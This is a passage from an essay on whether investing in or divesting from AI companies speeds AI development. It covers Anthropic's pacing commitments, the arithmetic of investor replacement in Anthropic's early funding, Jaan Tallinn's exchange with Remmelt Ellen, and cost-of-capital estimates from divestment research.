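- Frontier developers give outside evaluators ongoing access to their work, similar to an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help.
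- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and within hours Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) argues that Anthropic's promise is credible because evaluators cost money and compromise confidentiality, whereas the other two steps also bind its competitors.

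The promise's effect is less clear. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) compared the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron, and argued that the industry will capture them unless a government backs them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz praised the commitment but wrote in December that both companies were giving evaluators less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

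Agreeing to slow down together is harder. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, warns that US antitrust law may treat such an agreement as competitors restricting output. According to Lawfare, Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did too.

A simple model shows why both sides of the proliferation argument have a point. Suppose there are three leading companies, and each would accept a slowdown with probability 0.8, whatever the others decide. The chance that all three accept is 0.8³, or 51%. Adding a fourth company with the same probability lowers this to 41%. If the fourth company is certain to accept, the chance stays at 51%, and if its example also raises the others' probability to 0.9, the chance rises to 73%. Real companies watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent, but whether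 one more competitor helps still depends on how likely it is to accept a slowdown and how much it influences the others.

Critics doubt that Anthropic is that fourth company. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that Amodei's rules would burden new companies and protect established ones. But keeping out newcomers would also limit proliferation, so someone who worries mainly about the number of competitors might see this as an advantage. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but says it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he was not worried enough to delay going public.

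Amodei's essay also contains evidence for the critics. He wrote that "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make AI's risks worse, and that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. His company, Anthropic, was one of the competitors. In 2023 it declined to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause, saying it did not sign petitions. Tallinn concluded that "Plan A failed," having hoped that the labs he funded would sign.

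Amodei now says a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from such weak models, but that an extra year or two today could be very valuable. If he is right, the time lost to any speed-up Anthropic caused in its first years was less valuable than time lost now. That would weaken the case against its early investors and strengthen the case against adding to the race in 2026. Ellen would presumably answer that governments could have used the earlier years to write rules, even if researchers had little to study.

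In his November essay, Amodei acknowledged "a real tension" because a leading company can pull others upward more strongly, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He added in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz emphasized this point because it means Anthropic could set an example from second place. An investor who accepts Amodei's theory would then have a reason to keep Anthropic near the frontier, but a much weaker reason to help it get ahead.

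## Whether other investors would have supplied the money

When people blame Jaan Tallinn for speeding up AI, his main answer is that somebody else would have paid for Anthropic if he hadn't. The estimates so far are based on the opposite assumption, that nobody else would have given Larkspur the $10 million if the investor hadn't.

### The arithmetic of replacement

If an investor puts I dollars into a company and others would have supplied a share d of that money without her (the replacement share), the company ends up with only (1 − d) × I more than it would have had. The table gives the result for a $10 million investment. Its last column applies the earlier formula, assuming that compute grows fivefold a year and that the company's budget would be 10% larger if all $10 million were new money.

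| Replacement share (d) | New money | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | 22 days |
| 0.5 | $5 million | 11 days |
| 0.9 | $1 million | 2.3 days |
| 0.99 | $100,000 | 5 hours |

An investment's expected effect is a tenth as large if the probability that others would have supplied the money is 0.99 rather than 0.9. Nobody could tell those two values apart for a real company, and someone who says that others would almost certainly have invested could mean either.

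These results are averages, and funding rounds often either raise the full amount or fail. Suppose there was a 90% chance that others would have supplied the whole $10 million and a 10% chance that nobody would have supplied any of it. The average replacement share is then 0.9, but if the start-up couldn't open without the money, there is a 10% chance that it exists only because the investor funded it.

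The formula also covers only one company. When an investor takes a venture fund's place in Larkspur's round, the fund still has that money to invest. If d is 0.9 and the fund puts half of the displaced $9 million into another AI company, AI development as a whole gains $5.5 million, not $1 million. A fund that backs all kinds of software might instead invest the money in a company that makes payroll software.

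### What makes an investor easy to replace

Before a company has a product, only people who can judge its founders and their idea are likely to invest, and there may be few of them. Later it can show revenue, which any fund can assess. A strong reputation can partly make up for a founder's lack of revenue. Funds also compete to invest during a boom and hold back in a slump.

The price other investors would have paid also affects d, the share of the money they would have supplied. Larkspur's venture fund paid $20 million for a fifth of the company. Suppose the next most interested fund values the company at only $80 million because it needs a 20% annual return. If the founders refuse to sell more than a fifth, that fund pays them $16 million, and d is 0.8. If they agree to sell a quarter, they get the full $20 million and d is 1, though they keep less of the company.

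Replacement also requires the company to turn money away, or to stop looking once it has enough. If Larkspur would take every dollar on offer, a second fund's money would add to the first investor's rather than replace it. So the more funding-constrained a company is, the less an investor can rely on the replacement argument.

### Who paid for Anthropic in 2021

Anthropic (2021) announced on 28 May that it had raised $124 million, mainly for research that needed a lot of computing power. Tallinn led the round, which usually means negotiating the terms that the other investors accept. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, James McClave and the non-profit Center for Emerging Risk Research. The announcement mentioned "others" but named no venture capital firm.

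NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* cites the data company PitchBook's valuation of Anthropic at about $461 million, while the Estonian business daily Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) gives $623 million. If both figures include the new money, the investors bought between a fifth and just over a quarter of the company. Tallinn's share of the round isn't public. CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* reports a Forbes estimate that he put about $60 million into Anthropic over this round and the next, so he probably supplied less than half of the $124 million.

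Anthropic's founders had reasons to be choosy about investors. Matuschak's *Anthropic AI* quotes a Financial Times report that traced their split from OpenAI to differences over its direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion. In Anthropic's announcement, Dario Amodei said he was thrilled to have investors who supported the company's mission, and that he expected to focus on research for the time being. Ordinary investors also had reasons to hesitate. Amodei later told Kahn, in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, "We didn't have any idea about how we would make money."

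Some evidence suggests that other investors did hesitate. Anj Midha, a venture capitalist and early investor in Anthropic, described the company's first fundraising in the 20VC interview *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026). The episode page says that 21 of 22 venture capital firms turned the company down. A summary of the interview, Podcast Digest's *The Early Days of Anthropic & How 21 of 22 VCs Rejected It*, adds that Midha had made the introductions himself and that most of the firms asked what GPT-3 was. It also reports that the founders had hoped for $500 million and lowered their target to about $100 million.

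Some of these details may be unreliable. Podcast Digest says that Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and Amazon helped to close this round, but Bankman-Fried invested in 2022 and Amazon in 2023. The story also flatters Midha, since it says 21 other investors missed what he saw. But if the founders did want $500 million, they would probably have accepted a venture fund's money as well as Tallinn's, which makes it more likely that his money added to the total instead of replacing another investor's.

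Other investors might still have funded Anthropic despite the twenty-one refusals, since a company needs only a few to say yes. Venture firms funded other language-model start-ups in this period, though for smaller sums. Cohere, founded by former Google researchers, raised $40 million in September 2021. Adept, whose founders included a former OpenAI vice-president, raised $65 million in April 2022. If Anthropic could have raised only as much as Cohere or Adept, the replacement share for its $124 million would have been between about a third and a half. Its founders had led the work on GPT-3, so it could probably have raised more.

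Anthropic's second round, in 2022, again relied heavily on people in or near effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the movement, Bankman-Fried led this $580 million round, and Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again. Tallinn says FTX supplied $500 million of it in exchange for non-voting shares. It is a little odd that one company supplied most of the money if venture firms were eager to invest by then, but Bankman-Fried may have offered better terms. Founders who want to keep control have good reason to like an investor who accepts non-voting shares.

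Spark Capital, a large venture firm, led a $450 million round in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. Spark's Yasmin Razavi told Forbes that the investment was the biggest check in the firm's history and "a big leap of faith". She justified it by saying that "this was the team that built GPT-3". The founders' reputation clearly could attract venture capital, but Razavi still had to write two long memos to make her case to her partners.

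### Tallinn's exchange with Ellen

Tallinn addressed this question in a 2025 reply to Remmelt Ellen's essay on Anthropic. He accepted that it was fair to ask why someone who fears AI would invest in it, but he thought his critics were wrong to imply that AI would have advanced much more slowly without him. He wrote that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that if he had declined to invest, venture capital would most likely have funded Anthropic from the start, as it had several other companies founded by people from OpenAI.

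Ellen answered that Anthropic would have found it harder to start up without Tallinn and Moskovitz. He thought the wider community of people worried about AI mattered even more, and argued that Anthropic could have lost much of its early support if they had treated a new frontier developer as a danger instead of welcoming it. He acknowledged that this would have alienated the founders, and that the community would have lost any profits and its influence over them.

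Tallinn disagreed about the money, saying the founders would have raised an equivalent amount from other investors, perhaps at a better valuation, and would have had no more difficulty setting up the company. He thought they chose investors like him because they didn't want venture capitalists' interest in profit to play a big part in their early strategy. He said it was unclear to him whether pointing to investors who shared their aims had helped the founders hire their first staff, but he thought it plausible.

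Ellen then agreed that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars from venture firms anyway. He may have conceded too much, since Midha's account, published the following year, suggests that most venture capitalists in 2021 didn't understand what the company was for. The best-known cases of investors rushing to fund former OpenAI staff are also more recent. Safe Superintelligence, for example, raised $1 billion in 2024 without a product, but by then investors had seen what ChatGPT could do.

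The claim about a better valuation is hard to reconcile with a CNBC report, relayed by NDTV Profit, that Tallinn did not expect Anthropic to be profitable. An investor who can accept no profit can usually pay more than one who needs a return. A venture fund would have had to be considerably more optimistic than Tallinn to offer a better price.

But Tallinn knew the founders and may well have known who else wanted to invest, so his opinion deserves some weight even though he has an obvious reason to prefer it. He would be right about the money if the founders turned down venture capital or stopped looking once they had enough from people they trusted. That is possible, but founders determined to avoid venture capital would have been unlikely to let Midha introduce them to 22 firms. They may have wanted a sympathetic lead investor and been happy for venture funds to follow.

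The replacement share for the whole round was therefore probably well below 0.9. If it was 0.5, the investors together gave Anthropic $62 million that it would not otherwise have had, and if it was 0.8, about $25 million. Replacement money might also have come later. If the founders had needed another six months to raise the full amount, their first experiments would have started later.

#### Displacing "money that doesn't care"

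Tallinn wanted to change who owned AI companies. "My philosophy has been that I want to displace money that doesn't care," he told Semafor in 2023. This only works if the replacement share, d, is high, meaning that other investors would otherwise have supplied most of the money. If d is 1, his investment adds nothing to Anthropic's budget, and an owner who worries about AI replaces one who doesn't. If d is 0, he displaces nobody, and his entire investment adds to Anthropic's budget.

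If other investors would have supplied most of the money anyway, his investment might have slowed AI down. Investors who needed a quick return might have pressed Anthropic to release its 2022 version of Claude before ChatGPT came out, which could have started the rush among its rivals several months earlier. Nobody can check this, and the founders might have held Claude back whoever owned the company.

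Tallinn doesn't claim to know that the overall effect was good. When Ellen asked whether the safety work his money supported had made up for the extra competition, he agreed that this was an open question. He said that doubts about whether something does more good than harm often come up in debates at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which he gives grants. A world in which he had declined to invest in Anthropic doesn't seem obviously better to him, though he allowed that the difference might not be visible yet.

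#### One investor or all of them

Tallinn mostly considered what would have happened if he had declined to invest, while Ellen also considered what would have happened if everyone with similar concerns had declined. In that second case, other investors could replace a much smaller share of the money.

Suppose three alignment-motivated investors each put $40 million into a company. If any one of them had declined, the other two and some later investors would have replaced 90% of her money, so each can say that she added only $4 million, for a total of $12 million. But if all three had declined, outsiders might have supplied only $36 million of the $120 million, which means the three together added $84 million.

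Tallinn granted that the criticism is fair if it applies to the policy that people like him follow rather than to his own decision, and he mentioned that Wei Dai had declined to invest. How much this matters depends on whether one investor's refusal would have influenced the others. As the lead investor, Tallinn probably had more influence on them than anyone else in the round. If he had publicly refused because he thought a new competitor was too dangerous, some of the other safety-minded investors might have refused too.

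### A small stake in DeepMind

Tallinn has a better case that he was replaceable at DeepMind. He has objected to being described as one of its original funders, saying that his investment fund missed the first round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company. Google reportedly paid £400 million for DeepMind in 2014, which would have made the stake worth about £4 million.

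By the second round, other people had already judged DeepMind worth backing, and the company could have replaced a 1% shareholder without finding a very rich investor. His money therefore played a fairly small part in the events that led to the founding of OpenAI. But any influence he had as a board member can't be measured by how easily DeepMind could have replaced his money.

### Why early investors matter more

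In a 2019 talk, John Halstead, then head of applied research at the charity Founders Pledge, argued that when an ethical investor sells shares on a large stock market, traders who care only about profit will buy them, so the share price soon recovers. Far fewer people know about any one opportunity in venture capital or angel investing, in which individuals put their own money into young companies. If one investor declines, there may be nobody ready to replace her. Halstead saw the most promise for ethical investors in companies "on the brink of financial viability", whose survival can depend on one investor's money.

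He recommended such investments in companies that do good, for example by selling meat substitutes that reduce animal suffering. But if early money matters most to these companies, it also matters most to companies that do harm. This counts against early investors in AI companies, including those who chose a company for its concern about safety. An investor can't easily claim that her money was decisive for a start-up's safety research but irrelevant to its part in the AI race, since it paid for both.

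Anthropic in 2021 looks a lot like the companies Halstead described, with no product, no plan for making money and few investors who understood its technology. Unlike most start-ups, it had founders who were already famous in their field. Its survival is therefore less likely to have depended on one investor, but whoever funded it was also helping an unusually capable team.

Halstead also said that an investor should ask what other businesses would have done if the one she funded had never existed. He gave the example of a different social network taking Facebook's place. Even if Anthropic could not have started without Tallinn, OpenAI was ahead of it in 2021 and would have kept building larger models. Early investment in Anthropic may have had little effect on the most advanced systems, however much of the money other investors would have supplied. This argument became weaker as Anthropic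 caught up.

### When capital is abundant

Anthropic had plenty of willing investors by 2025. It raised $3.5 billion that March at a valuation of $61.5 billion, and by September it was worth $183 billion, according to Äripäev. Mint's *Who is Jaan Tallinn* puts its last private valuation, in 2026, at $965 billion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the investment firms Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia led that year's May round. The round raised $65 billion, and backers were trying to increase their stakes before the company listed its shares, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic finalises $65bn funding deal to surpass OpenAI's valuation*.

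An investment of $10 million would have been about 0.015% of that round. If one investor had declined, Anthropic could almost certainly have sold the shares to another at the same price, so d was probably above 0.99. Halstead's reason for thinking private investors matter more largely no longer applied, because hundreds of funds knew about Anthropic and could study its sales. An investor this easy to replace would still have received the profits and could have given them away.

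The argument that other investors would have supplied the money is much weaker for very large investors. A company may struggle to replace someone who offers $10 billion, or may have to sell the shares to others at a lower price. The argument is also weaker for companies that are having trouble raising money, as OpenAI was in December 2026. Most of the money from an investor who joined its unfinished $20 billion round might have been money that OpenAI would not otherwise have raised, even though it was one of the world's best-known companies.

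OpenAI's difficulty also matters to people who invest elsewhere, because a fund that loses its place in one AI company's round may invest in another's. If an investor had put $10 million into Anthropic's May round with a replacement share of 0.99, Anthropic would have gained $100,000. If the funds she displaced had then put a fifth of their $9.9 million into OpenAI, OpenAI would have gained almost $2 million, about twenty times as much as Anthropic.

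## What buying or selling listed shares does

Buying or selling listed shares can only affect AI development indirectly, mainly through the share price. Most alignment-motivated investors can't join private funding rounds, so listed shares are their only option. They may well already own shares in Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Amazon, even if only through an index fund, which holds a little of every company in a market.

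### From a sale to the company's costs

Suppose ten investors each own a tenth of Larkspur, and one of them sells for ethical reasons. The other nine already own as much of it as they want at the current price. Buying more would mean losing more if Larkspur failed, so they will only do so at a slightly lower price, even when they know the company's prospects haven't changed. Paying less for the same expected profits gives them a higher expected return, which means a higher cost of capital for Larkspur.

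After its listing, Larkspur has 12.5 million shares. If the sale lowers the price by 1%, from $45 to $44.55, the company may notice in several ways:

- **New shares.** To raise $50 million, it has to issue about 1,122,000 shares instead of 1,111,000.
- **Acquisitions.** If it pays for another company in shares, it has to hand over 1% more of them.
- **Pay.** Employees whose contracts promise a fixed dollar amount of shares receive more shares.
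- **Borrowing.** Lenders get their money back before shareholders do, so a high market value reassures them. If it falls, they may charge more interest.

A lower share price can even benefit a company's executives. Davies and Van Wesep point out in *The Unintended Consequences of Divestment* that companies typically grant chief executives either shares worth a fixed dollar amount or options to buy shares at the price on the day of the grant. An executive who is due $1 million of shares gets 10,000 of them at $100 but 11,111 at $90. If the price later recovers to $100, her shares are worth about $111,000 more than if the divestment campaign had not lowered the price.

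### Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate

The best-known estimate of the effect on the cost of capital comes from two finance professors, Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The impact of impact investing*. They modeled a stock market in which some investors refuse to hold "dirty" shares, meaning those of companies that harm society or the environment. Everyone else cares only about risk and return. They found that the refusal raises the dirty companies' cost of capital by approximately

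M × V × s ÷ (1 − s) × (1 − ρ²).

Here M is the extra return investors expect from shares over a safe investment, V is the dirty companies' share of the market's value, s is the ethical investors' share of all invested money, and ρ is the correlation between the returns on dirty and clean shares.

For the United States, they put V, the dirty shares' fraction of the market, at 27% and s, the ethical investors' fraction of the money, at 2%. When the ethical investors sell their dirty shares, the investors with the other 98% of the money have to buy them. Dirty shares then rise from 27% to about 27.6% of the remaining investors' portfolios, an increase of V × s ÷ (1 − s), or roughly half a percentage point.

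The investors who buy the dirty shares can make room for them by selling clean shares to the ethical investors. The two kinds of share mostly rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.93, so only 1 − 0.93², or about 14%, of the variation in dirty shares is a risk that clean shares don't already carry. The buyers want compensation only for that risk. With M at 6%, Berk and van Binsbergen calculate that the cost of capital rises by 0.44 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). A project that needed to earn 10% a year would then need to earn 10.0044%.

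They also tried less favorable assumptions. Industry groups that promote ethical investing have claimed that it accounts for as much as a third of all investment, and that figure raises the estimate to 10.6 basis points. They write in their summary that ethical investors would need over 80% of the market to have a significant effect. By the formula above, 80% would add about 0.9 percentage points, which could make a company cancel projects. The formula has no sudden threshold, but the effect grows much faster once few buyers remain.

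To test the theory, they studied what happens when a company joins or leaves FTSE4Good US, an index of companies that meet ethical standards. The largest social index fund in the world tracks this index, so it has to buy shares in companies that join and sell its shares in those that leave. Using data from 2002 to 2021, they found that joining raised a company's share price by 0.24%, which was too small to distinguish from chance. If a typical share has a duration of 30 years (roughly, the average wait for its profits), a price rise of that size would lower the company's cost of capital by 0.8 basis points.

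This test was very unlikely to find a large effect, because the fund held about $12 billion in 2021, when US shares were worth $50 trillion. The result is good evidence that ethical investing on that scale has little effect on companies, but it can't show what would happen if a third of investors took part.

A 2019 study described in Advisor Perspectives' *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (2022) found a much bigger difference. It used ESG scores, which rate companies on environmental, social and governance standards. Companies whose scores were one standard deviation lower had expected returns 13 basis points higher per month, or about 1.6 percentage points a year. This is hundreds of times Berk and van Binsbergen's main estimate. But investors may demand higher returns from low-scoring companies because those companies are more likely to face lawsuits or new regulations,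 and they would do so even if nobody had divested.

### Applying the formula to AI companies

Berk and van Binsbergen's dirty group contained so many kinds of business that it behaved much like the rest of the market. A handful of AI companies have more risks in common, such as a sudden loss of confidence in the technology, so other shares are a poorer substitute for theirs. AI shares can also rise and fall more sharply, which matters because the full formula multiplies the result by the variance of the dirty shares' returns divided by the variance of the market's. Berk and van Binsbergen could ignore this ratio because their two variances were about equal.

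The last two rows of the table show how much this could matter, using invented but plausible figures. In both rows, AI companies make up a quarter of the market, have a correlation of 0.7 with other shares, and are twice as volatile as the market, so their variance is four times as large.

| Case | Targeted companies' share of the market | Ethical investors' share of the money | Correlation | Rise in cost of capital |
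|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27% | 2% | 0.93 | 0.44 basis points |
| Narrower definition of "dirty" | 18% | 2% | 0.8 | 0.79 basis points |
| Highest estimate of ethical investing | 27% | 33% | 0.93 | 10.6 basis points |
| AI companies, same support as the main estimate | 25% | 2% | 0.7 | 6.2 basis points |
| AI companies, far less support | 25% | 0.02% | 0.7 | 0.06 basis points |

With the same number of ethical investors, the effect on AI companies is about fourteen times the main estimate, so the 0.44 figure shouldn't be applied to them unchanged. But 2% of the market was $1 trillion in 2021, and no group of investors with that much money is refusing to hold AI shares because of catastrophic risk. Even the last row is based on about $10 billion of divestment, and its effect is smaller than Berk and van Binsbergen's.

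The formula also treats AI companies as a group. An investor who sells only Alphabet will probably affect its cost of capital less than the table suggests, because a buyer can offset the added risk by selling Microsoft, which faces many of the same risks. The effect would be larger for a company with no close substitute on the stock market.

### How far prices move, and for how long

Participants in the 2023 forum discussion *Which stocks or ETFs should you invest in to take advantage* disagreed about whether ordinary purchases move prices at all. One argued that professional fund managers control trillions of dollars and each have a target price for a share, buying below it and selling above it, so the price depends on their opinions and not on who is trading. Another replied that small investors had clearly moved some prices, including those of the video game retailer GameStop and probably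 Tesla.

The economists Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen gave evidence for the second view in *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (2021). They estimated that each dollar moved into the US stock market raises the market's total value by about $5. Many funds have rules that keep a fixed proportion of their money in shares, so few sell when the whole market becomes more expensive. If Gabaix and Koijen are right, fund managers don't push prices back to where they were.

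However, the $5 figure is for the whole market. A single company's share price responds less to buying and selling, because investors can replace one company's shares with another's much more easily than they can replace shares in general. Studies of single companies suggest that each dollar of buying adds about $1 to the company's market value.

Which figure applies depends on what the investor does with the proceeds. Someone who sells Alphabet shares and buys supermarket shares is only moving money within the stock market, so the $1 figure applies. Someone who sells an index fund and buys government bonds takes money out of the stock market, and each dollar withdrawn might reduce the market's value by $5. If AI companies make up a quarter of the index, they would lose $1.25 of that, and companies the investor doesn't object to would lose the other $3.75.

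A company can't spend its market value. The earlier estimate that selling $300,000 of Microsoft shares would cost Microsoft's AI work $500 assumed the sale would lower the share price by one cent for a month. The commenter in *Ethical AI investments?* thought both figures were probably big overestimates.

The one-cent figure certainly looks too high. Microsoft has about 7.4 billion shares, so a one-cent fall in the share price takes $74 million off its market value, or nearly $250 for each dollar sold. If each dollar sold removed only $1 of market value, but the drop lasted a full year, the same method would put Microsoft's cost at about $240. Its AI work would lose $24, which is less than a hundredth of a cent per dollar of shares sold.

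The effect on share prices may not last even a year. Halstead, in *Is impact investing impactful?*, said that prices probably recover within about six months of a divestment campaign. He added that there must be some tipping point, since an industry in which nobody invested wouldn't exist. A six-month recovery is hard to reconcile with Gabaix and Koijen, who expect prices to stay lower for as long as the money stays away. The Larkspur example gives a reason to expect a small lasting effect, because the remaining owners still hold more of the company than they would want at the old price.

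### Christiano's case for selling a little

Even a very small effect might be worth having if it costs almost nothing. Christiano (2019) argued in *Analyzing divestment* that the first dollar of divestment is extremely effective for this reason, and that many people should reduce their investments in harmful companies.

Imagine an investor whose portfolio has exactly the mix of shares that she would choose on financial grounds alone. If she sells a little of one company, she loses some expected return but also gets rid of some risk. At the best mix these two almost cancel out, or she would have chosen a different mix to begin with. The further she moves from it, the less they cancel. In the standard model of portfolio choice, the yearly cost is

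½ × a × σ² × x² × W,

where a is how strongly she dislikes risk, σ is the volatility of the shares (the typical size of their yearly swings), x is the fraction of her portfolio that she moves, and W is the portfolio's value. Take a risk aversion of 3, which is fairly ordinary, and a volatility of 30%. Moving 1% of a $1 million portfolio then costs her ½ × 3 × 0.3² × 0.01² × $1,000,000, or $13.50 a year.

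Because x is squared, a sale ten times as large costs the seller a hundred times as much, but its effect on the company is only ten times as large because the effect is proportional to the amount sold. The effect in Berk and van Binsbergen's formula is also roughly proportional when few investors take part, so halving s roughly halves the change in the cost of capital. They and Christiano can therefore agree about how companies respond and still disagree about whether selling is worthwhile, because Christiano compares the effect with the seller's own cost.

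The table compares the two for an investor with $1 million, using the revised estimate for Microsoft.

| Shares sold | Yearly cost to the investor | Reduction in AI spending |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.1 cents | 0.8 cents |
| $1,000 | 14 cents | 8 cents |
| $10,000 | $13.50 | 81 cents |
| $100,000 | $1,350 | $8.10 |

The reduction exceeds the cost only for sales below about $600. Under the commenter's original assumptions, the limit would be about $12,000. Christiano is right that a small enough sale affects the company more than the seller, but here the total effect of such a sale is a few cents. If the price recovers after six months and the investor stays out, she also keeps paying the cost after the effect has ended.

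Some people can sell much more than this without losing anything. An employee of an AI company may have most of her savings in its shares, so selling some of them reduces her risk at little cost. For others, Christiano suggested funds that would bet against harmful companies and buy shares in similar but harmless ones, leaving investors with much the same risks as before. This would be difficult for AI, because the companies whose shares behave most like an AI developer's are often other AI developers or their suppliers.

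### Hillebrandt's replies

Hauke Hillebrandt, who wrote a report with Halstead on ethical investing, rejected Christiano's conclusion for several reasons. He doubted that divestment changes share prices much. He argued that even if it does, a company that earns plenty of cash doesn't need to raise capital, so a lower share price mostly hurts its shareholders.

He accepted that the first dollar of divestment is nearly free but thought the total effect couldn't be large, because the costs rise with every further dollar and somebody has to set up the funds and decide which companies to bet against. Christiano himself had said this was hard and that the funds would appeal only to an unusual audience.

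Hillebrandt also compared divestment with other ways to spend the money. Christiano had suggested that an investor could "sacrifice <$1 to reduce EvilCo's output by >$5". Hillebrandt suspected that this was unrealistic, because companies could then cripple their competitors by betting against their shares. But he assumed an even better ratio, ten to one, and applied it to fossil fuels, an industry with revenue of roughly $10 trillion a year and emissions of 35 billion tons. At that ratio, shutting the industry down would cost $1 trillion, which he thought would do more good if spent on clean energy research.

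His point about competitors isn't very convincing, since Christiano's ratio is for small sales and gets worse as they grow. The comparison with fossil fuels has a similar problem, because a person can sell a few shares without trying to abolish the industry, and can also donate to research. The small totals are a more serious objection. In the example above, the investor could give $13.50 a year to an AI safety organization, and that donation would only need to do more good than an 81-cent cut in Microsoft's AI spending.

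Another participant in the exchange found Christiano more convincing on share prices but agreed with Hillebrandt about scale. This person guessed that reducing the biggest technology companies' output by 1% would take around $10 billion, and wasn't sure that doing so would be good. Hillebrandt preferred mission hedging, which means keeping such shares and donating more if they do well.

### What companies do when capital gets more expensive

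In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, Hartzmark and Shue (2024) measured how companies' greenhouse gas emissions, relative to their output, changed when raising money became easier or harder. The fifth of companies with the highest emissions became cleaner when capital was cheap and dirtier when it was expensive, while companies with low emissions hardly changed. This finding about pollution contradicts the assumption, held by most people who favor divestment, that a company does less harm when its capital is more expensive.

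Hartzmark and Shue illustrate this with two large US companies. Martin Marietta, which makes building materials, emitted about 1,000 tons of carbon per million dollars of revenue in 2021, while the insurer Travelers emitted about one. Cheap capital can't make Travelers much cleaner. Martin Marietta had invested in cleaner production and cut its emissions per ton of cement by about 8% between 2016 and 2019. They calculate that if it undid such improvements to save money, it would add around a million tons a year, 30 times what Travelers emits.

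A company might pollute more because its business is going badly, not because capital is expensive. To account for this, they looked at how each company reacted to the returns of the *other* companies in its industry, which its own emissions are unlikely to affect. They also used more direct measures of changes in the cost of capital. One compared high-dividend companies with others at times when investors especially wanted dividends, which makes capital cheaper for the high-dividend companies. The results were similar in each case.

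Their explanation is that a higher cost of capital makes companies favor projects that return money sooner. Suppose Larkspur can spend $10 million on a project that returns $12 million after one year or on another that returns $22 million after five. At a 15% cost of capital, the returns are worth $10.4 million and $10.9 million today, so Larkspur chooses the five-year project. At 20%, they are worth $10 million and $8.8 million, so it chooses the one-year project. For a polluter, the quicker project is often to keep running old equipment.

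Whether this would make AI more dangerous depends on the two projects. If the quick one is releasing a model now and the slow one is a year of safety testing, expensive capital does harm. But the slow project could equally be a huge data center for the next generation of models, and then expensive capital slows AI down. A cleaner factory requires more investment than a dirty one, but in AI, faster progress usually requires more investment.

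The results also may not transfer to AI because Hartzmark and Shue mostly measured emissions per unit of output. By that measure, a company that halved its output and emitted 10% more per unit would count as worse, even though it polluted much less in total. Someone worried about the pace of AI cares about the total. Some of their evidence also concerns companies in financial distress, and divestment won't bring Alphabet close to that. They take no position on whether ethical investors have changed the cost of capital. Their work is therefore best read as a warning that an AI company with less money isn't necessarily more careful, and it would apply more to a struggling start-up than to a giant.

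### Whether the technology giants still have enough cash

Mowshowitz made an exception for Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft on the grounds that they had nearly unlimited cash in early 2023. Someone in *Which stocks or ETFs should you invest in to take advantage* objected that technology companies had just laid off many workers and seemed to have less cash to spare than before. The layoffs were a poor guide to future spending, since the companies went on to spend far more than they ever had.

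Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on data centers and other long-lived assets in 2025 and, after the first quarter of 2026, planned to spend about $725 billion that year. By July, Amazon had raised its plan to about $220 billion, according to Fortune, and SiliconANGLE reported that Alphabet's was $195–205 billion.

Amazon no longer fits the description. Its operations brought in $139.5 billion in cash in 2025, but only $11.2 billion was left after it paid for property and equipment. Even if its operations bring in 30% more in 2026, it will fall almost $40 billion short of its planned spending and have to use its savings or borrow. Alphabet's operations brought in about $165 billion in 2025, and that amount would have to grow by over 20% to cover its planned spending.

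Both companies have borrowed money. Amazon sold $15 billion of bonds in November 2025. Alphabet sold bonds in dollars and euros the same month, and 100-year bonds in pounds in February 2026. Meta, which Mowshowitz had left out of his exception, borrowed $30 billion in a single bond sale in October 2025.

Apple still fits well. In its 2025 financial year it invested only about $13 billion in property and equipment and spent around $90 billion buying back its own shares. Microsoft was in between. Its operations brought in about twice what it paid for property and equipment in the year to June 2025, though that spending has risen quickly since.

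The share price matters more to Amazon and Alphabet now than it did when Mowshowitz wrote, because a company that raises tens of billions of dollars a year has to care what that money costs, unlike one that spends only its own cash. But a company that borrows doesn't necessarily have trouble raising money. Investors who lend to Alphabet for a century clearly expect to be repaid, and it could probably borrow much more if it wanted to.

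One investor's trades would still have little effect. If Amazon borrowed $40 billion and a divestment campaign raised its interest rate by 0.44 basis points, the effect Berk and van Binsbergen estimated for all ethical investors combined, it would pay an extra $1.8 million a year. That is less than a thousandth of 1% of its planned spending. Even the 6.2 basis points in the more pessimistic AI example would cost Amazon only about $25 million a year.

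A general loss of confidence in AI would have a very different effect. If Amazon's shares fell by half because investors no longer expected its data centers to pay off, lenders would probably charge the company more, and its board might well cancel some of the data centers. Mowshowitz's reason for the exception has weakened, at least for Amazon and Alphabet, but his conclusion still holds for anyone whose trades are too small to change what other investors believe.

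## Anthropic's stock market listing of November 2026

Buying a listed share normally sends money to another investor, but almost all of the money from buyers in Anthropic's IPO went to Anthropic. The listing was therefore mostly primary investment, on a very large scale.

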